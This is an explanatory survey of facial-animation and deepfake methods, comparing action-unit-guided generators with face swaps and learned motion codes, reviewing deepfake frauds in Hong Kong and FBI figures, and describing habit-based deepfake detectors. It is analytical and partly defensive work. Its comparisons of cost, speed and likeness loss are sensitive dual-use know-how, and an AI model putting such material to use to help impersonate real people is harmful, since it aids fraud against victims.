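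The second stage turns the intensities into a simple picture of a face, either a set of landmarks or a rendered mesh, and feeds it to the diffusion model through a small added network. The 3D face still serves as a rough guide, but nobody has to sculpt or scan one for each target. A guidance setting controls how strongly the action units affect the image. At every step, the model estimates the noise with and without the action units, and the setting multiplies the difference. If one value in the estimate is 0.40 without them and 0.44 with them, a setting of 3.5 turns the difference of 0.04 into 0.14.

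### The same generator with and without action units

Lyu and colleagues retrained MEMO on their own data and compared it with the same generator plus action units. This comparison, called an ablation, isolates what the action units contribute. They tested both versions on two collections of acted speech: MEAD, with eight emotions, and CREMA, with six.

They used several automatic scores. PSNR compares each generated frame with the real one pixel by pixel, on a logarithmic scale. SSIM compares local patterns of light and dark, and equals 1 for identical pictures. FID uses a network to extract features from each picture, then measures how far the features of the generated pictures, as a group, differ from those of real ones. The two landmark distances measure how far points on the mouth or the whole face lie from their positions in the real video. For the sync score, another network rates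 how well the lips match the sound.

| | MEAD, without | MEAD, with | CREMA, without | CREMA, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PSNR (higher is better) | 23.19 | 23.35 | 24.28 | 24.29 |
| SSIM (higher is better) | 0.7345 | 0.7395 | 0.7410 | 0.7413 |
| FID (lower is better) | 11.12 | 10.97 | 8.39 | 8.24 |
| Mouth landmark distance (lower is better) | 2.07 | 1.86 | 1.97 | 1.93 |
| Face landmark distance (lower is better) | 2.25 | 2.16 | 2.43 | 2.40 |
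| Sync (higher is better) | 6.99 | 6.63 | 6.09 | 6.21 |

Most of the differences are tiny. The gain in PSNR on MEAD means the typical pixel error fell from about 17.7 to 17.3 brightness levels out of 255. The clearest gain is in mouth position, which came 10% closer to the real video on MEAD but only 2% closer on CREMA. Lip sync got slightly worse on MEAD, perhaps because the predicted action units were not perfectly aligned with the sound.

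Action units raised the sync score of Hallo, the weaker of the two generators, from 4.95 to 6.02 on MEAD, but on CREMA they moved the mouth further from its true position.

These comparisons don't include emotion, the main reason for adding action units. In a separate test by Lyu and colleagues, a classifier recognised the intended emotion more often as they increased the guidance setting. Image quality improved at first and then declined, and they chose 3.5 as the best compromise. They also asked 25 people to compare 32 pairs of clips from AUHead and a newer version of Hallo, and the participants favoured AUHead in 68% of the overall judgements. However, AUHead appears to have been built on a different generator, either MEMO or the original Hallo, so some of the preference may have nothing to do with action units.

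### Action units against emotion labels

Chang, Xu and colleagues (2025) report a much larger effect in *Talking Head Generation via AU-Guided Landmark Prediction*. Their system takes a portrait, an audio recording and the intensities of 18 action units for every frame. One network converts the audio and intensities into the positions of 162 facial landmarks, and a diffusion model generates the video from the portrait and those positions. Chang and colleagues reasoned that a generator given only intensities has to infer where each movement should go, and can produce unstable expressions.

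They trained the system on MEAD and tested it on 1,000 clips. In the ablation, they replaced the action units with one of MEAD's eight emotion labels, or with an emotion that a small network guessed from the sound:

| | Emotion label | Emotion guessed from sound | Action units |
|---|---|---|---|
| FID (lower is better) | 29.38 | 32.47 | 18.00 |
| Mouth landmark distance (lower is better) | 2.57 | 2.76 | 2.29 |
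| Sync (higher is better) | 1.48 | 1.48 | 1.69 |
| Emotion accuracy (higher is better) | 47.6% | 48.2% | 78.0% |

Emotion accuracy is the share of clips in which a separate classifier recognises the intended emotion. The gain of 30 percentage points is less decisive than it looks, because Chang and colleagues used OpenFace to measure the action units from the same videos that the system was supposed to reproduce. At 25 frames a second, the action units gave the system 450 numbers per second about the correct answer, compared with a single label for the whole clip. The test is closer to reenactment, with the real video as the driver, than to a comparison of two ways of requesting an emotion.

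For the emotion score, Chang and colleagues also describe converting each emotion label into a fixed combination of action units, such as AU6 and AU12 for happiness. They don't make clear whether the 78% came from these combinations or from the measured intensities.

Labels can also work better than they did in this ablation. EAT, an earlier system that uses the same eight labels, reached 70.4% in the same paper, which reduces the advantage of action units to about eight points. Chang and colleagues object that EAT gives everyone nearly the same version of an emotion. It always lowered the brows for contempt, even when the actor in the real clip had raised them. Their own system copied the raised brows and the timing of blinks, but it does not model personal style, so the same intensities produce similar movements on everyone.

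### Turning an emotion up or down

*Geometry-guided Emotion Modulation for Controllable and Photorealistic Emotional Talking Face Generation* (Hu, Sun and colleagues, August 2026) uses blend-shape weights more narrowly. Its system, GemTalk, uses a learned code to choose the emotion and ARKit's coefficients to set its strength.

The learned code is a list of numbers that a network extracts from the voice. These numbers define an arrow whose direction represents the emotion. Training compared only directions, so (3, 4) and (6, 8) counted as the same, although the second arrow is twice as long. The length was therefore arbitrary, and a faint smile might have a longer arrow than a broad grin. GemTalk rescales the arrow using blend-shape coefficients, which a separate diffusion model predicts from the voice and the portrait. A penalty discourages changes in the arrow's direction.

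Hu and colleagues kept 45 of the 52 coefficients and dropped the other seven, which stayed close to zero in their recordings. The dropped coefficients included those for squinting the cheeks and wrinkling the nose. This is odd, because actors performing happiness and disgust usually make both movements. The tracking software may have missed them.

The system learned from 15.8 hours of ordinary speech and about 34 hours of acted emotion. Hu and colleagues then added its parts one at a time:

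| | FID (lower is better) | Emotion accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Generator without emotion | 43.4 | 17.1% |
| With learned emotion codes for face and lips, coordinated | 35.5 | 53.6% |
| With blend-shape coefficients as well | 31.6 | 59.3% |

The learned codes raised emotion accuracy by about 36 points, and the blend shapes raised it by about six more. The blend shapes also reduced FID by 11%. When Hu and colleagues removed the penalty on changes of direction, accuracy fell to 32.9%, so blend shapes can lower accuracy if a designer connects them badly.

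The benefit of this design is that users can edit the expression. By multiplying the ten coefficients most closely associated with an emotion, a user can gradually widen a grin into a laugh while the voice stays the same. Hu and colleagues demonstrate this with pictures but don't measure how accurately the face follows a requested change.

Their viewer study helps to separate emotion from general realism. Fifty people rated videos from 1 to 5. GemTalk received 4.2 for emotion, while Sonic, a generator without explicit emotion control, received 1.9. The two scored nearly the same for lip sync (4.3 each) and for preserving the person's identity (4.2 and 4.1), and Sonic's videos were smoother.

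Scores from these three papers can't be compared, because the researchers used different clips and prepared them differently. MEMO's FID on emotional speech is 11.1 in Lyu and colleagues' tests, 33.3 in Chang and colleagues' and 42.9 in Hu and colleagues'.

### Learning the face fit and the picture together

In Face2Face and Deep Video Portraits, errors in fitting the 3D face model carried over into the picture. *JOLT3D* (Park, Park and colleagues, 2025) trains the fitting and the image generation together. One network estimates the weights of 55 FACS-based blend shapes, the head's position and the direction of gaze. Another warps a reference photograph to match these estimates and repaints it. When the result differs from the real frame, training corrects both networks, so the first learns to estimate the weights that produce the best picture.

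To keep the controls separate, Park and colleagues changed only the mouth shapes during training and penalised any change elsewhere in the picture. This makes JOLT3D suitable for dubbing. A diffusion model predicts 35 mouth weights from the new soundtrack, and the other 20 weights keep their values from the original video. Two other programs repaint a rectangle over the lower face and tend to leave the chin where it was, so the face looks too long or too short when the jaw position should change with the new words. JOLT3D moves the chin before it replaces the mouth.

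In tests where people drove their own faces, JOLT3D beat three other systems based on 3D face models. On HDTF, a collection of talking-head videos from YouTube, its FID was 11.3, compared with 16.4 for the best of the others. It did less well when someone else drove the face. Park and colleagues used a face-recognition network to measure how closely the result resembled the target, with 1 as a perfect match. JOLT3D's score fell from 0.949 to 0.833, while a rival system, Real3D-Portrait, scored 0.887. On a second collection, VoxCeleb2, JOLT3D scored 0.652 and Real3D-Portrait 0.808.

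That is a serious weakness for impersonation, and it casts doubt on Tripathy and colleagues' hope that a list of facial movements would not carry the driver's identity. Park and colleagues consider it impossible to separate expression from identity completely, especially with a single picture.

For dubbing, the program LatentSync got better sync scores than both JOLT3D and the real videos, so a high score doesn't guarantee natural lip movement.

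JOLT3D has no ablation that replaces the FACS shapes. The methods it was compared with also used 3D face models, so the results are better evidence about joint training than about action units. Park and colleagues chose these shapes because people can understand them. They argue that FLAME, a popular model whose expression components come from statistics, has little advantage over a learned code, since neither is easy to interpret. Some of the FACS-based controls did not work well, as puffing the cheeks had too little effect and some mouth shapes moved the teeth.

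### Lower cost or more control

The table below compares the current systems. The training happens once and serves every target.

| | Lyu and colleagues | Chang and colleagues | Hu and colleagues | Park and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Material from the target | one portrait | one portrait | one portrait | one picture, or the video to dub |
| Other input | speech | speech, action units for each frame | speech | a driver's video, or speech |
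| Equipment in the tests | one A100 graphics card | two A6000 cards | four A6000 cards | one RTX 3090 card |
| Training | 36 card-hours, plus a ready-made generator | no total given | no total given | about 64 card-days |
| Time per clip | not given | not given | 15 seconds, length of clip not given | about 4.5 minutes for 30 seconds |
| Control | 24 action units and their overall influence | 18 action units | strength of the emotion | 55 shapes, including gaze |

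Unlike Deep Video Portraits, these generators need only a single portrait for most uses and don't have to be trained for each new person. This is possible because they have already learned from many other people's faces. Action units aren't required, since MEMO and Sonic also work from one portrait and a recording without them.

Using action units takes a little more computing time and memory. Lyu and colleagues needed 36 graphics-card hours to train their system to predict and use them. In GemTalk, predicting the blend-shape coefficients lengthened generation from 13.9 to 14.7 seconds and raised the memory requirement from 9.6 to 10.3 gigabytes, which some gaming cards have.

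In return, the user can choose an expression that the soundtrack alone might not produce. Lyu and colleagues took action units from an emotional reading of a sentence and applied them to a neutral reading of the same words. This could save users the work of finding a suitable driver or generating a clip repeatedly until the face looked right. None of the four papers timed users trying to achieve a particular expression, so they don't show how much work this saves.

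The ablations suggest that action units improve realism only slightly when the generator is already good. Their effect on emotion is larger, but its size is uncertain. It was about six points in GemTalk and 30 in Chang and colleagues' more favourable test. Control over emotion would help a forger who wants a politician to sneer at a particular word, but the generator alone may be enough to show someone calmly reading a statement.

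### What the researchers say about misuse

Of the four recent papers, only *AUHead* discusses misuse. In an ethics statement, Lyu and colleagues, who have published their code, acknowledge "possible misuse for deepfakes", bias in the generated faces and risks to privacy. They call for responsible data selection, fairness tests, clear documentation and careful deployment, but don't explain what careful deployment would involve.

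Chang, Hu, Park and their colleagues don't mention the risk of misuse, although each of their systems can animate a real person's photograph. The earlier papers introduced the technique for harmless uses. Pumarola and colleagues suggested using GANimation in film, photography, fashion and online shopping. Eight years later, Lu and colleagues cited it as an example of work that contributed to deepfake technology.

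## Fakes made without action units, and the tools behind known frauds

Action units save a forger work only if making a fake without them takes more work. The original deepfake method, a face swap, doesn't use action units. Later systems can animate a single photograph with a motion code, a list of numbers that a neural network learns to use to describe facial movement.

### Face swaps with one encoder and two decoders

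*DFGC 2022* (2022) credits the original face-swap network to a Reddit user called "Deepfakes". The network has one encoder, which turns either face into a short list of numbers, and a separate decoder for each face. Lin and colleagues used the same design to make skin textures for MetaHumans.

To make a fake, the software sends a picture of the actor through the encoder and then the target's decoder. That decoder has learned to draw only the target, so it draws the target's face with the actor's expression.

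The swap works only if the encoder's numbers mean the same thing for both people, because otherwise the target's decoder could not use the numbers produced from the actor's face. According to *The DeepFake Detection Challenge (DFDC) Dataset* (2020), sharing the encoder encourages it to learn what the two faces have in common, such as lighting and pose, while each decoder learns one person's features. The numbers have to describe the lighting and the angle of the head as well as the expression, and nobody assigns one of them to the smile, so a user who wants a broader smile has to film the actor smiling more broadly.

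*DeepFaceLab* (Petrov, Gao and colleagues, 2020) describes a popular program for making such swaps. The program needs a video of each person, but the two don't have to make matching expressions. It finds and aligns the faces, trains the network, then matches the new face's colour to the footage, blends its edges and sharpens it. These last steps replace much of the compositing that artists did by hand for Digital Emily.

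In their tests, Petrov and colleagues limited training to about three hours on one gaming graphics card. The faces were only 96 pixels square, so a larger, sharper face would take longer. The program preserved pose and expression better than two older methods on 500 videos from FaceForensics++. However, the older methods' fakes came with that collection, and Petrov and colleagues considered the models behind them poorly trained.

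The original method requires separate training for each pair of people, according to *Towards High Fidelity Face Swapping* (2026), so a forger who changes actors has to train again, even for the same target.

### Ten points that a network chose for itself

Siarohin, Lathuilière and colleagues (2020), in *First Order Motion Model for Image Animation*, removed the need to train on each target. Their system takes one picture of the target and a video of a driver. They trained it on 19,522 clips of faces from YouTube. The network received one frame of a clip and had to reconstruct a second frame using only the first frame and 60 numbers describing the second.

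Those numbers describe ten keypoints. For each point, two numbers give its position and four describe how the picture around it stretches, turns or skews. The researchers didn't tell the network where to put the points, but they did require the points to move with the picture when they distorted it in a known way. *Low Bandwidth Video-Chat Compression using Deep Generative Models* (2020) notes that the points do not necessarily match precise locations on the face, so there may be no point for the lip corner and no number for AU12.

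To draw a pixel at position z in the new frame, the software looks up a position in the target's photograph. Near keypoint k, that position is

sₖ + Jₖ(z − dₖ)

where dₖ is the keypoint's position in the driver's frame, sₖ is its position in the photograph, and Jₖ contains the local stretching and turning. Suppose, with invented figures, that the keypoint is at (100, 80) in the driver's frame and (90, 84) in the photograph. If nothing has stretched, a pixel at (103, 80) takes its colour from (93, 84). If the driver's skin has stretched to twice its width there, Jₖ halves the horizontal distance, and the colour comes from (91.5, 84).

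Another network combines the ten local movements into one for the whole picture. It also marks areas that the photograph doesn't show, such as the inside of a closed mouth, and a generator then fills them in. To avoid copying the driver's proportions, the system transfers only the driver's movement since the first frame. This works best if the driver starts in roughly the same pose as the target.

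Siarohin and colleagues compared their system with Monkey-Net and X2Face, which also learn their own motion codes. When reconstructing face videos at 256 by 256 pixels, their system misplaced facial landmarks by 1.3 on average, compared with 1.9 for Monkey-Net and 7.7 for X2Face. People preferred its animations to Monkey-Net's in 68% of comparisons and to X2Face's in 96%. The system also animated a robot arm and people doing tai chi, for which no action units exist.

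### LivePortrait and its "implicit blendshapes"

Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *LivePortrait*, use keypoints in three dimensions and separate expression from head movement. The keypoints' positions are

x = s(cR + δ) + t

where c is the arrangement of points for the target's face, R turns the head, s changes its size and t moves it across the picture. The expression is in δ, which shifts each point individually. The published sizes of the network's layers imply 21 points, so δ has 63 numbers. Deep Video Portraits used 64 expression coefficients for the same job, but those came from sculpted and scanned faces.

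Guo and colleagues call the points "a kind of implicit blendshapes". Changing a single number doesn't produce a recognisable movement, because a blink or a smile requires changing several together. In normal use, the combination comes from the driver's video. The software adds the driver's change since the first frame to the expression in the photograph. If one number is 0.10 in the photograph and goes from 0.02 to 0.07 in the driver's video, the result is 0.10 + (0.07 − 0.02) = 0.15.

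LivePortrait builds on an earlier system. Because that system learned without labels, it kept the eyes parallel to the head and did not transfer winks well. Guo and colleagues therefore guided LivePortrait's training with ten landmarks on the eyes and lips. They also added small networks that open or close the eyes and lips by a requested amount.

These controls give LivePortrait two of the sliders an animator would expect, without a rig. They help when the driver's face differs from the target's. A driver with small eyes moves the eyelids only a short distance in a blink, which may not be enough to close a target's larger eyes. LivePortrait can instead copy the proportion by which the driver's eyes close. If the driver's eye opening falls from 0.20 to 0.05, a quarter of its starting value, an opening of 0.40 in the target photograph falls to 0.10.

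LivePortrait produces a frame in 12.8 milliseconds on an RTX 4090, a high-end gaming card. At that rate, the network takes about 12 seconds to generate a 30-second clip at 30 frames a second. JOLT3D, which uses FACS-based shapes, took about 4.5 minutes for a clip of that length on an older card. Neither needs training for a new target, but Guo and colleagues first had to train LivePortrait's main network on 69 million video frames, which took about ten days on eight A100 cards.

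When people drove their own faces, LivePortrait scored 32.0 for PSNR and 0.82 for SSIM on one standard collection, slightly better than the diffusion models in the comparison. It scored 0.91 for resemblance to the target, where 1 is a perfect match. In a test on different portraits, with other people as drivers, it scored only 0.39 for resemblance. JOLT3D also lost some of the target's likeness when someone else was the driver, so a learned code doesn't prevent this loss.

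X-Portrait, a diffusion model, kept more of the likeness, with a score of 0.58, but its head-pose error was three times as large. A face that follows the driver less closely can stay closer to the photograph, which may explain part of the difference. LivePortrait also has trouble when the photograph and the driver's video show the head at very different angles.

### Making the motion code from sound

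Microsoft's VASA-1 works from a photograph and a speech recording, without a driver's video. *VASA-1* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2024) describes a network that separates a picture into codes for appearance, identity, head pose and facial movement. The movement code includes the lips, brows, gaze and blinking, which many earlier systems handled separately.

To keep head pose out of the movement code, training used two frames of the same person, A and B. It gave B the head pose from A, and gave A the facial movement from B. Both results should show A's pose with B's expression. Any difference between them meant the pose and movement codes were still mixed, and training corrected it. Another correction, for transfers between different people, raised the average resemblance score from 0.72 to 0.80.

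A diffusion model then learned to generate the pose and movement codes from speech. The user can also set the main direction of gaze, the distance from the camera and an emotion "offset", which strengthens or slightly alters the emotion in the voice. Xu and colleagues did not design the offset to produce an emotion that conflicts with the voice, although AUHead's action units allow this.

VASA-1 generates up to 40 frames a second at 512 by 512 pixels on one RTX 4090, with a starting delay of 170 milliseconds. In tests on one-minute speeches, it scored 8.0 for lip sync, above the 7.2 for real videos. Its Fréchet Video Distance, a version of FID for short clips, was 106, compared with 29 for real videos, so a large gap in overall realism remained.

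### Generators of whole scenes

In 2024, diffusion models that generated video frames themselves were usually too slow for live conversation. They could also change parts of the scene that should have stayed the same. Guo and colleagues show a statue disappearing from the background in one system's output and the pattern on someone's clothes changing in another's. Researchers have since worked on making these models faster, and *StreamAvatar* (2025) presents streaming diffusion models for real-time interactive avatars.

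Generators without action units were still competitive in 2026, as Sonic's ratings against GemTalk's showed.

General video generators such as OpenAI's Sora 2 and Google's Veo 3, both released in 2025, produce a whole scene with sound. The user describes the facial expression in words, which requires less preparation than setting blend shape weights for every frame, but a prompt such as "a slight sneer" leaves the exact strength and timing to the model.

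### What these methods need

The table compares the four methods whose technical details are published. The training times include only the work a user has to repeat for each new target.

| | DeepFaceLab | First Order Motion Model | LivePortrait | VASA-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Material from the target | video | one picture | one picture | one picture |
| Other input | an actor's video | a driver's video | a driver's video | speech |
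| Equipment in the tests | one GTX 1080 Ti card | not given | one RTX 4090 card | one RTX 4090 card |
| People | an actor and a user | a driver and a user | a driver and a user | a user |
| Training for a new target | about 3 hours at 96 pixels square | none | none | none |
| Speed | not given | not given | about 78 frames a second | up to 40 frames a second, live |
| Control | the actor's performance | the driver's movements | the same, plus eye and lip opening | gaze, distance, limited emotion |

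The three newer methods need only a single picture of the target, with no rig or scan. Action units therefore can't reduce the material needed much further.

### Learned codes against explicit coefficients

Xu and colleagues argue that 3D face models can reconstruct a face inaccurately or limit the expressions it can make. A learned code can include any movement that helps to reproduce the training videos, even if no modeller made a shape for it. But they acknowledge that, without an explicit 3D face model, VASA-1 can produce "texture sticking", in which skin detail doesn't move properly with the face.

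Siarohin and colleagues argue against using 3D models because many kinds of object don't have one. This matters for animating a robot arm, but a forger imitating a person can use one of many existing face models. Supporters of explicit coefficients, such as Park and colleagues, value them because people can understand and edit them.

Direct comparisons do not settle whether action units or learned codes are better. ICface, which used action units, got better image scores than X2Face, which used a learned code of 128 numbers. But X2Face was a weak baseline, since the First Order Motion Model also beat it easily with a learned code of only 60 numbers.

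A newer comparison is between VASA-1 and SadTalker, which predicts the coefficients of a 3D morphable model from sound. On the one-minute speeches, VASA-1 scored 8.0 for lip sync and 106 for Fréchet Video Distance (lower is better), against SadTalker's 5.5 and 215. When Xu and colleagues trained VASA-1's motion generator on a tenth of the data, the lip-sync score stayed at 8.0 and the distance rose to 147, both still much better than SadTalker's. The amount of motion data therefore doesn't explain the whole lead, though the systems also generate their pictures differently, which may contribute to it.

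Guo and colleagues' results show how much these other differences matter. Their comparison includes FADM, a diffusion model that refines the output of a keypoint system with the help of 3D face coefficients. In the test with different people as drivers, three of the systems scored as follows:

| | How the system describes movement | FID (lower is better) | Expression error (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
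| Face vid2vid | learned keypoints | 82.9 | 0.829 |
| FADM | learned keypoints and 3D face coefficients | 95.4 | 0.816 |
| LivePortrait | learned keypoints | 58.0 | 0.677 |

LivePortrait builds on face vid2vid. Better data, network design and training improved face vid2vid's scores far more than FADM's coefficients did. A fair test would change only the description of movement, which none of these comparisons does.

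### The Arup case

The best-known deepfake fraud took place in Hong Kong in January 2024, when an employee of Arup, a British engineering firm, transferred HK$200 million (US$25.6 million) in 15 payments after a video conference with what looked like senior colleagues. Police did not name the company at first, but Arup later confirmed to Fortune (2024) that "fake voices and images were used."

Baron Chan, an acting senior police superintendent, said that everyone in the meeting except the victim was an impersonation, according to HKFP (2024). The fraudsters had found video and audio of the people they impersonated on YouTube. They recorded the fake videos in advance, so there was no conversation with the victim.

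The Hong Kong Government's *LCQ9*, a written answer to a legislator in June 2024, explains how the fraudsters managed this. They first sent an email that appeared to come from the chief financial officer in Britain. After giving instructions in the meeting, they ended it on a pretext and continued by instant message. This made the video much easier to produce, because it didn't need to include answers to live questions. The fraudsters could also have discarded any take that looked wrong.

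The public accounts don't establish which technique the fraudsters used. China Daily (2024) describes software that put real people's faces onto other footage, which would be a face swap, and matching footage of the executives to recorded voices, which would be lip-sync. The fraudsters may have used both for different participants, or the newspaper may have described one technique in two ways. The government's answer names no software, and the case was still under investigation at the time.

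In May 2024 an employee of another multinational joined a nearly 30-minute video conference with a fake chief financial officer. The loss was close to HK$4 million. Police believed that the fraudster had altered public videos and played them during the meeting, as in the Arup case.

### Face swaps in loan and romance frauds

The first deepfake fraud that Hong Kong police solved involved HK$200,000. Between September 2022 and July 2023, a group used stolen identities and what the government calls an AI face-swapping program to apply for loans online. Police arrested nine people.

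In October 2024 police announced 27 arrests at a much larger operation in an industrial building in Hung Hom. RTHK's *'Syndicate used deepfake to defraud through romance'* (2024) puts the losses at more than HK$360 million, or about US$46 million. Members of the group started online relationships with their victims and persuaded them to invest in cryptocurrency on fake trading platforms. The South China Morning Post lists victims from Hong Kong, mainland China, Taiwan, India and Singapore.

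The Standard reports that most of the scammers were men, who often posed as women and used generated pictures to create attractive profiles. The Record's *Hong Kong police bust fraud ring that used face-swapping tech* says they used face-swapping for video. According to Dark Reading's *Hong Kong Crime Ring Swindles Victims Out of $46M* (2024), the scammers changed their faces and voices live during video calls.

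Unlike the fraudsters in the Arup case, these scammers needed a face that could answer questions but didn't have to match anyone the victim knew, so a small error in likeness would have gone unnoticed. It's unclear from the accounts whether the faces belonged to real women. It's also unclear how much of the money depended on the video calls, since victims also saw photographs, exchanged messages and used the fake trading platforms.

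Police arrested 31 people from a similar group in Kowloon Bay a few months later. RTHK's *31 arrested over investment 'scams'* (2025) puts the losses at more than HK$34 million and quotes Superintendent Fung Pui-kei, who also spoke of "AI face-swapping technology" but didn't identify the program.

Official statistics may not fill these gaps. In July 2026, a legislator asked how many blackmail cases since 2025 had involved deepfakes. The Hong Kong Government replied in *LCQ11* that police had received 2,143 blackmail reports up to May 2026 but kept no count of those involving AI, which they treat as a tool rather than a separate kind of crime.

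### The FBI's figures

The United States publishes a total, but it covers much more than video. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) counts 22,364 complaints with AI-related information and $893 million in losses. These made up about 2% of all complaints to the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center in 2025 and 4% of the losses.

Investment fraud accounts for $632 million of the AI-related losses. Some of these schemes used fake videos of celebrities or company leaders, but the FBI also includes schemes that used AI to write mass messages. Business email compromise, in which criminals trick companies into sending payments, accounts for $30 million. Arup's loss alone equaled about 85% of that figure. These scams can involve generated emails or cloned voices as well as fake video. Romance and related confidence scams account for another $19 million, some of it from calls that used a cloned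 voice to imitate a relative in trouble.

The FBI does not give a separate figure for video in any of these categories. It says many victims of investment fraud don't realise how far AI may have been involved, so the total probably misses some cases. The total may also include cases that people wrongly attributed to AI, because it is based on their reports. The FBI did not record AI as a category in 2023 or 2024, so the figures don't show a trend.

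The FBI describes fake job applicants whose lip movements don't fully match the voice, and whose coughs or sneezes can be heard but not seen. These faults suggest that the sound and picture were processed separately. A face swap, a lip-sync fake or a changed voice over real video could each produce them, so they don't identify the software.

### Does any case point to a FACS rig?

None of these accounts mentions action units, blend shapes or a rig. Police or press reports specify face-swapping in the loan fraud and both romance rings, and an ordinary face swap doesn't need a FACS rig. But police and journalists may use "face-swapping" loosely for any program that gives a caller another face, which could include a reenactment system that uses blend shapes.

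The Arup evidence is consistent with more kinds of software. The fraudsters could have used the executives' public videos with a face-swap program, a lip-sync program or a reenactment system such as Face2Face, whose expression shapes came partly from FACS-based rigs. A fraudster could use any of these without knowing how the software represented a smile. Some face-swap programs also contain 3D face models unrelated to action units. DeepFaceLab, for instance, can use one to align faces turned away from the camera.

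The known cases therefore provide no evidence of a FACS rig, but they don't rule one out. Police seized a large amount of computer equipment from the Hung Hom group, and examining the software on it might identify the method, but the public reports of the case don't include such an examination.

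## Recognising a person by facial habits: the world-leaders detector and avatar fingerprinting

Barack Obama tends to tilt his head up when he smiles and down when he frowns, according to *Protecting President Zelenskyy against Deep Fakes* (Boháček and Farid, 2022). An actor who drives Obama's face in a reenactment, or whose face a forger replaces with Obama's, may not share this habit. A lip-sync fake keeps Obama's real head and brow movements but adds mouth movements that don't match them. Software with a model of how Obama moves could detect either mismatch, even without examples from the program that made the fake.

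### Turning habits into 190 numbers

In *Protecting World Leaders Against Deep Fakes* (2019), Agarwal, Farid and colleagues built a detector of this kind for five American politicians: Barack Obama, Hillary Clinton, Bernie Sanders, Donald Trump and Elizabeth Warren. They ran OpenFace on YouTube videos in which the politician spoke facing the camera. For every frame they kept the intensities of 16 action units, along with the nod of the head, its tilt towards a shoulder, the width of the mouth and the gap between the lips. They left out blinking, which was not distinctive enough, and turning the head from side to side, which depends on whether the speaker is addressing one person or a crowd.

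They divided the footage into overlapping ten-second clips and calculated how closely each pair of measures rose and fell together. Twenty measures make 20 × 19 / 2 = 190 pairs, so each clip became a list of 190 correlations. For two measures x and y, the correlation is

r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √[Σ(x − x̄)² × Σ(y − ȳ)²]

where x̄ and ȳ are the averages over the clip. A negative result means that one measure tends to fall as the other rises. Here is an example with invented values for five moments in a clip:

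| Moment | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inner brow raise (AU1), both people | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Target's upward head tilt, degrees | 2 | 0 | 4 | 8 | 6 |
| Driver's upward head tilt, degrees | 6 | 4 | 8 | 0 | 2 |

The average is 2 for the brows and 4 degrees for both heads. Multiplying the target's brow and head deviations from these averages and adding the products gives 4 + 4 + 0 + 4 + 4 = 16. The squared deviations add up to 10 for the brows and 40 for the head, so r = 16/√400 = 0.8. The driver's brows and head cover the same ranges as the target's, but the products add up to −12 and r is −0.6, because the driver looks down when raising the brows while the target looks up.

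Doubling or halving all the values of one measure leaves the correlation r unchanged, so the method tolerates some of OpenFace's errors. OpenFace estimates AU20, the lip stretcher, poorly, yet several of the most useful correlations for Obama involved it. The detector can use inaccurate measurements of AU20 as long as the error recurs in the same way whenever Obama speaks.

Agarwal and colleagues couldn't collect every kind of fake in advance, so they trained a classifier, a one-class support vector machine, on authentic clips alone. It treats each clip as a point in 190-dimensional space and draws a boundary around most of the authentic points. A new clip scores above zero inside the boundary and below zero outside it. The researchers used some clips of strangers to set how tightly the boundary fit. Training the classifier to separate Obama from strangers would have worked badly, because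 lip-sync fakes of Obama resembled him much more than they resembled strangers.

Agarwal and colleagues downloaded video of each politician, from 4.4 hours for Warren to 18.9 hours for Obama. They selected by hand the passages where the politician was talking, no other face was visible and the camera was fairly still, which left 2.2 to 12.5 hours per politician. They trained on four-fifths of the clips and kept the rest for testing.

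### Results on the fakes of 2019

*Protecting World Leaders Against Deep Fakes* reports its fullest results for Obama. The tests included comedians who impersonate him, face swaps that put his face on those comedians, reenactments driven by them, and lip-sync fakes. The table gives the AUC.

| | Strangers | Impersonators | Face swap | Lip-sync | Reenactment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 190 correlations, ten seconds | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.83 | 0.97 |
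| 190 correlations, whole passage | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| Best 29 correlations, ten seconds | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.98 |

Lip-sync fakes were the hardest to detect because most of the movement in them is Obama's own. Keeping only the 29 most useful correlations helped a great deal, but Agarwal and colleagues chose those 29 using a tenth of the clips of strangers, impersonators and fakes, so that version was partly tuned to the kinds of fakes it was tested on. For the other four politicians, the average AUC on ten-second clips was between 0.92 and 0.98 with all 190 correlations.

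Despite these high scores, the 190-correlation detector recognised only 30% of authentic ten-second clips when Agarwal and colleagues set it strictly enough to let through just 1% of lip-sync clips. A newsroom using that setting would have rejected most real clips of Obama. When the detector judged whole passages instead, it recognised 70% of the authentic ones.

Heavy compression had little effect on the 29-correlation version, which still scored between 0.92 and 0.97, because movements such as nods remain visible after compression removes fine detail in the skin. Detectors from *FaceForensics++*, which look for faults in the picture, fell from 0.84 to 0.71 on the face swaps and did no better than guessing on the lip-sync fakes at either quality. Short clips caused more difficulty, with an average AUC of 0.80 for two seconds of video, compared with 0.96 for ten and 0.98 for twenty.

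A change of setting reduced performance far more. The Obama model, trained on his weekly addresses, scored 0.91 on other videos in which he spoke to the camera, such as his announcement of Osama bin Laden's death. It scored 0.61 on interviews in which he looked at the interviewer, or paused and looked down while thinking. Adding interviews to the training footage raised this to 0.82. The detector may therefore mistake a real video of a leader in an unfamiliar situation for a fake, and leaders are most likely to behave unusually in a crisis.

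### President Zelenskyy's hands

In March 2022, a few weeks after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, a crude deepfake appeared to show President Volodymyr Zelenskyy surrendering. Boháček and Farid responded by building a detector trained on Zelenskyy alone. To cover changes in his manner, they collected 506 minutes of video from four settings: public addresses, press briefings, a bunker and conversations in an armchair.

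They also added his gestures. Software tracked the horizontal and vertical positions of both shoulders, elbows and wrists, giving 12 measures. Together with the original 20, these give 496 correlations, 240 of which link the face or head to the arms. The table shows the percentage of ten-second clips that each version classified correctly.

| Correlations used | Other world leaders | Real Zelenskyy | Lip-sync fakes | Surrender video |
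|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face and head only | 91.7 | 94.7 | 17.4 | 83.9 |
| Arms only | 77.4 | 95.0 | 12.1 | 33.3 |
| All 496 | 100.0 | 97.1 | 94.9 | 100.0 |

The jump on lip-sync fakes is remarkable, but it comes from three videos totalling two minutes. It is also hard to explain, because the most distinctive pairs linked Zelenskyy's nodding to the height of his elbows and wrists, and a lip-sync fake normally changes neither.

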